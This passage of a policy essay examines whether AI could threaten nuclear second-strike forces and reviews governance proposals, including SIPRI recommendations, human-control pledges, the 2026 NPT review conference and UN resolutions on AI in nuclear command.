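If better tracking raised the chance of destroying each launcher from 90 to 99 per cent, an almost hopeless attack on 60 launchers would probably succeed, but an attack on 400 would still almost certainly fail. Missile defence would help the attacker further. If each launcher carried one missile and the defence stopped half of those that survived, the chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 55 to 74 per cent against the smaller force, and from 2 to 13 per cent against the larger one. A sane leader would still hesitate at a one-in-four risk of nuclear retaliation. But the smaller state would have to wonder whether its enemy might take that risk, and whether the enemy believed the odds were even better.

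The assumption of independence leaves out causes that could affect every launcher at once. Bad weather, a convincing decoy or a flaw in the tracking software could spoil the whole attack, while a stolen patrol schedule or a breach of the command network could expose all the launchers. In an extreme case, the tracking method has a 90 per cent chance of working against every launcher and a 10 per cent chance of failing against all of them. Each launcher still faces a 90 per cent risk, but the chance of losing all 60 rises from 0.2 per cent to 90 per cent.

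Diversity therefore gives a force protection that numbers alone do not, because a method that exposes trucks on roads is unlikely to expose submarines too. The calculation also leaves out time, and the remaining launchers may fire unless the attacker hits everything almost simultaneously.

### Can hiding keep pace with finding?

Chernavskikh and Palayer rely on Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, for their claim that large forces will survive. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, a condition in which each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a nuclear attack. Glaser explains that the side that wanted to retaliate had the advantage in the cold war because it could build very large numbers of warheads, hide submarines at sea and harden its silos, while missile defences never overcame their technical problems. Tens of weapons, or a few hundred at most, could inflict catastrophic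 damage, so only a small part of a large arsenal had to survive.

Glaser's article introduces a set of studies on whether small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technologies have changed this. He concludes that, overall, the studies suggest US prospects of limiting the damage from a major power's retaliation are "poor and declining". Part of his reasoning is about cost. According to *Variable MADness*, a commentary on the theory, modest spending on retaliatory forces can offset very large spending on the means to destroy them.

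The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) disputes how long that will last. The commentary sets out six requirements for a successful disarming strike and argues that meeting them at scale has always been physically possible but prohibitively expensive. If AI greatly reduced the cost of sensors, drones and analysis, the advantage Glaser sees for the defender could shrink. But AI could also make decoys cheaper. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, discusses Edward Geist's view that AI will aid deception and so help deterrence to hold. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the cost of finding nuclear forces will fall faster than the cost of hiding them.

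Speed could matter as much as cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Columbia-class submarine. The first has been under construction since 2020 and should be finished in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI sped up science enough, an adversary might discover a weakness long before the navy could correct it. The example isn't evidence that anyone has found such a weakness, but it is a reason to take "near term" literally, especially as AI has advanced quickly since Glaser wrote in January 2025.

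*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, covers three ways AI might defeat retaliation: locating and destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, disabling its command networks, or improving missile defence. The two analysts doubt that AI will succeed. One reason for doubt is that software can pick a submarine's faint engine noise out of a noisy recording but cannot recover a sound that never reached the microphone. Mobile missiles look more exposed, because satellites and drones can collect far more data on land than sensors can under the sea.

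Glaser asks whether enough nuclear weapons would survive. Benjamin Zala, whom Chernavskikh and Palayer cite for their claim that autonomous conventional weapons may undermine strategic stability, is more concerned with what would make a leader want to strike first. In a 2023 seminar at the Australian National University, *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?*, Zala proposed assessing AI as part of a wider growth in strategic non-nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *Strategic Stability and the Onset of a Third Nuclear Age* defines these as conventional forces able to compromise an adversary's nuclear capabilities. Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2025) summarizes the two dangers in Zala's 2024 article, which has the same title as the seminar. Humans may lose oversight of decisions about nuclear and strategic non-nuclear weapons, or they may keep it but rely on what machines tell them.

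Glaser and Zala can both be right. Most of Russia's arsenal might survive an automated attack on its bombers, and its president might still conclude, on bad advice, that something worse was coming. But Glaser's argument makes Zala's scenario less worrying for the largest powers, because a leader who trusts that the submarines will survive can wait. It is much less reassuring for Pakistan or North Korea, since it concerns advanced countries able to maintain large, survivable forces.

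Zala also sees a way AI could help the defender. Better surveillance and planning of movements could let a state detect an attack sooner and keep its forces out of reach, making a first strike less attractive. Zatsepina doubts that these benefits will outweigh the dangers while nuclear-armed states distrust each other so deeply. A small state would also have to afford the technology, and its rival could mistake its sensors for preparations to attack.

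## Proposals for reducing the risk, and the forums that could adopt them

Chernavskikh and Palayer write much less about remedies than about risks. They offer no detailed plan for the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose parties hold a review conference about every five years, or for the P5, the five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognizes (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Their SIPRI colleagues have made more detailed proposals, and governments have mostly discussed a narrower promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

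### What Chernavskikh and Palayer propose

They would start with scenarios, which are detailed accounts of crises in which AI contributes to escalation. Governments could use these to see which existing safeguards would still work and which need changing. A scenario can include both faulty advice and autonomous weapons to show how one makes the other worse. But scenarios cover only the dangers their writers thought of, and officials who know how their own forces would behave have good reason not to tell a rival.

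SIPRI tried the method in Stockholm on 22–23 September 2025. Diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, worked through three scenarios about how AI could affect nuclear escalation. SIPRI did not name the seven states or describe the scenarios in its announcement, but said the discussions would contribute to a forthcoming publication. The attendance shows that people from rival states will discuss the subject informally, though an expert at a workshop cannot commit a government to anything.

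Chernavskikh and Palayer hope that scenarios will also lead to training standards for people who use military AI. Users would learn to check information against several sources and systems, so that they could challenge a bad recommendation instead of leaving the responsibility to software. In the invented border crisis, checking a second source might have reminded the northern commander that his own side had bombed a depot near the launchers' base the night before.

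Cross-checking works only if the sources fail independently. Suppose two warning systems each raise a false alarm on one day in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If they share a satellite feed or an underlying model, they could both be wrong on one day in 100, and their agreement would make the commander more confident. Checking also takes time, and even a well-trained operator can check little while approving a target every 45 seconds.

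Another proposal is to require several layers of human authorization before any use of nuclear weapons, which would give more people a chance to catch a technical failure or a biased judgement. This would be hard to reconcile with launch-on-warning, because each approval takes up some of the few minutes available. It would also have come too late to stop the northern strike on the launchers, which was conventional. A government could require senior approval for conventional attacks on forces that might be nuclear, but Chernavskikh and Palayer do not suggest this.

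They recommend hotlines and notification regimes for both faulty advice and autonomous weapons. Over a hotline, the northern government could explain that it had no plans to attack the rest of the southern nuclear force. Under a notification agreement, it might have to announce a drone exercise near the border in advance. But a government under attack may assume that the caller is lying, and a government planning a surprise attack would not announce it. A commander who trusts the display also has no reason to use a hotline, because he doesn't realize there is a misunderstanding.

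None of these measures makes a missile launcher harder to find or destroy, so Chernavskikh and Palayer's proposals do more to reduce the risk of bad advice than to reduce the threat to second-strike forces.

### Limits on software and on behaviour

In March 2025, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan argued in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* for going beyond the "human in the loop" principle, which requires a person to take part in nuclear decisions. They proposed two tiers of rules. In the first, all nine nuclear-armed states would promise to keep human control over nuclear decisions. In the second, they would identify the nuclear systems where AI worries them most and agree on technical red lines for those systems.

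National rules would supplement the red lines by covering other military systems that affect nuclear weapons, such as missile defences and sensors under the sea or in space. These rules are the part of the proposal most directly relevant to second-strike forces. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan would define the rules by what a system does in relation to nuclear weapons. They hope this will avoid disputes about what counts as AI and keep the rules relevant as models change.

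In their October 2025 report, Su and colleagues add principles on testing and regular review. They expect most of the practical work to happen within individual states, where regulators could set higher standards for AI in nuclear-related systems. They point to the European Union's AI Act as a model, which imposes heavier duties on providers of riskier systems.

Su and colleagues also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as one "concrete and easily achievable goal". The ban might have to cover every autonomous platform that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, or states could evade it by calling their systems conventional. Su and colleagues believe that nobody operates an autonomous nuclear weapon system yet, and they want states to act now because technology often develops faster than rules. But Russia would have to give up or redesign Poseidon,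 its nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, so calling the goal easily achievable seems optimistic. The ban also wouldn't stop states from using purely conventional drones to hunt nuclear forces.

Su and colleagues expect states to resist blanket bans, so they also consider rules on behaviour. Precedents include Soviet–US agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989), and a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned naval encounters, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. New rules could cover uncrewed vehicles operating near missile submarines. Su and colleagues cite one potentially destabilizing activity, a December 2023 test in which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States used AI to process sonar data as a way of tracking Chinese submarines. Restricting such activities would address the threat to second-strike forces more directly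 than anything Chernavskikh and Palayer propose, but a state that is good at tracking submarines would have to give up part of its advantage.

On transparency, they recommend that nuclear-armed states publish their plans for AI in nuclear forces. They also suggest bilateral hotlines for AI-related operations, which they think could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. Russia and the United States set up a similar link for cyber activities under a 2013 agreement.

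Verification is the main difficulty with any limit on software. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan acknowledge that AI need not change a weapon's physical signature, so an inspector might not be able to detect it. Determining how much AI had influenced a human decision would be even harder. No nuclear-armed state is likely to give inspectors the necessary access to its command system, and one that did could install different software after they left.

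Training, notification and hotlines depend much less on inspection. An army benefits from training its own officers whether or not its rival does the same. Other states can often use satellites to check an announced exercise or missile test, and a navy that detects a drone trailing its submarine can object without knowing what software steers the drone. However, a notice about a software change is as hard to check as a ban on the software. These measures can prevent some misunderstandings, but they will not stop a government that wants the ability to disarm its rival.

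### The promise of human control

Governments have made the most progress on the first of Su, Chernavskikh and Wan's two tiers. In a 2022 working paper for the NPT's tenth review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States put the same language into the February 2023 version of a political declaration on military AI, but removed it before opening the declaration to other states that November. US officials said consultations with allies had shown a need for much more discussion. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons had worried in closed meetings that the principle might seem to legitimize nuclear use as long as a human ordered it.

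The wording appeared again in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action of the second REAIM summit, one of a series of intergovernmental meetings on responsible AI in the military domain. More than 60 countries endorsed the non-binding document, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended but did not endorse it. Two months later, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

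The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the dangers Chernavskikh and Palayer describe arise earlier. The REAIM text covers more because it includes the word "informing". It plainly applies to early warning, and might also apply to the intelligence a leader receives during a conventional war.

In the invented crisis, this broader reading would cover only one side's use of software. The pledge would apply when the southern president's staff use software to judge whether more attacks are coming, because they are informing a possible nuclear decision. It would not apply when the northern commander uses software to select the launchers as a target, because nobody on that side is considering nuclear weapons. The pledge might prevent a disastrous response to the strike, but not the strike itself. It also places no limit on conventional drones that threaten nuclear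 forces.

States have also not agreed on what "control and involvement" requires. An officer can be involved by passing on a software summary without checking it, but this adds little protection against automation bias.

In the same 2022 paper, the three governments described procedures to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". They did not mention AI here, but Chernavskikh and Palayer fear that AI will reduce that time. A state can keep this promise by slowing its own procedures, though it cannot control how quickly an enemy's missiles arrive.

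US policy on human control is stricter for nuclear decisions than for conventional weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review requires a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use and for the actions critical to informing them. For autonomous weapons generally, the Defense Department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Su and colleagues describe as a lower bar. If Chernavskikh and Palayer are right, decisions made under the Defense Department's rule for autonomous weapons could start a crisis that the nuclear rule is meant to contain.

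### What the forums have achieved

No existing forum combines all nine nuclear-armed states, a mandate that covers conventional AI, and the power to bind its members.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states involved | Main result on AI and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| P5 process | The five that the NPT recognizes | Discussion of AI in nuclear command, but no joint declaration |
| NPT review conferences | The P5; India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty, and North Korea says it has left | No agreed final document in 2026 |
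| REAIM | France, Pakistan, the UK and the USA endorsed the 2024 Blueprint | Non-binding text on human control |
| UN General Assembly | All nine | A 2025 resolution that none of the P5 supported |
| US–China talks | China and the USA | The 2024 statement on human control; an AI dialogue and incident channel in 2026 |

The P5 process, a dialogue among the five NPT nuclear-weapon states that began in 2007, seems the natural forum for a joint pledge, but Su, Chernavskikh and Wan say its progress stalled after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They add that Russia was reportedly reluctant to negotiate a shared commitment on human control. The five might also fear that limits on themselves would give the other four nuclear-armed states an advantage.

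The wider NPT meetings have made no more progress. In April 2025, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states that promotes nuclear disarmament, submitted a paper to the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 review conference. The paper listed risks from design flaws, biased data and AI's interaction with regional conflicts, which is close to Chernavskikh and Palayer's concern. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reported in *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* that the meeting ended without recommendations.

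At the review conference, the president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, circulated a first draft on 6 May 2026 that called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many states supported this and several wanted stronger text on AI in nuclear command. The second draft singled out AI among the emerging technologies that pose risks, according to the Association's *Into the Final Week*. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) compared the draft of 21 May with the previous one and found that a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies had replaced the language on human control.

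*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia had called the reference to human control unnecessary, while supporters of the reference included the Non-Aligned Movement, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. This is a guess about motives, and Russia is the only objector they name.

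The first draft also mentioned measures to reduce risks from "the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). This passage, which bears more directly on Chernavskikh and Palayer's argument, was also deleted. The final draft kept crisis communications and contacts between armed forces, which resemble some of the measures Chernavskikh and Palayer recommend. But Elbahtimy notes that a request for the P5 to "explore voluntary measures" had replaced an earlier call for notification and data-exchange agreements.

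Viet never put the final draft to a decision, and AI was not the main reason. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) identifies the most important dispute as the one over a line saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The US delegation insisted on keeping the line, and Iran refused to accept it. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed final document, and the next is due in 2031.

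The UN General Assembly can act without consensus, though its resolutions do not bind states. On 1 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on how they will ensure this. The preamble warns of distortions in decision making and "shortened action and response windows", much as Chernavskikh and Palayer do, but the demands apply only to nuclear command.

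The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine. Three of these had written the 2022 pledge. Their votes do not prove that they have abandoned it, because the resolution calls for more than the pledge does, including published policies. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained. RSIS still sees the resolution as a platform for further dialogue, and the Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session.

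States find it easier to agree on military AI when nuclear weapons are not the subject. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, compared with 115 to 8 for the one on nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Talks on conventional military AI could address risks that a nuclear pledge does not cover, but the states whose weapons matter most are also resisting limits there. UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking, which US and Russian opposition had weakened, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

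In March 2025, SIPRI researchers Su, Chernavskikh and Wan thought a separate forum on AI and nuclear weapons could be valuable. By October, Su and colleagues called a dedicated forum unrealistic because nuclear-armed states distrust one another and have unequal technology. They prefer to develop ideas at REAIM and in Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an informal US-launched initiative that includes nuclear-armed states from inside and outside the NPT. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan had already given one reason to do preparatory work outside the UN's disarmament bodies: some states without nuclear weapons see risk-reduction talks as a way to make possessing nuclear weapons seem normal.

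Two governments can reach an agreement faster than 190 can. After a US–China summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents. If the channel covers military incidents, it could serve much the same purpose as the hotlines SIPRI's researchers recommend. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such a commitment would go further than the 2024 statement because it would also cover a commander choosing conventional targets. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it.
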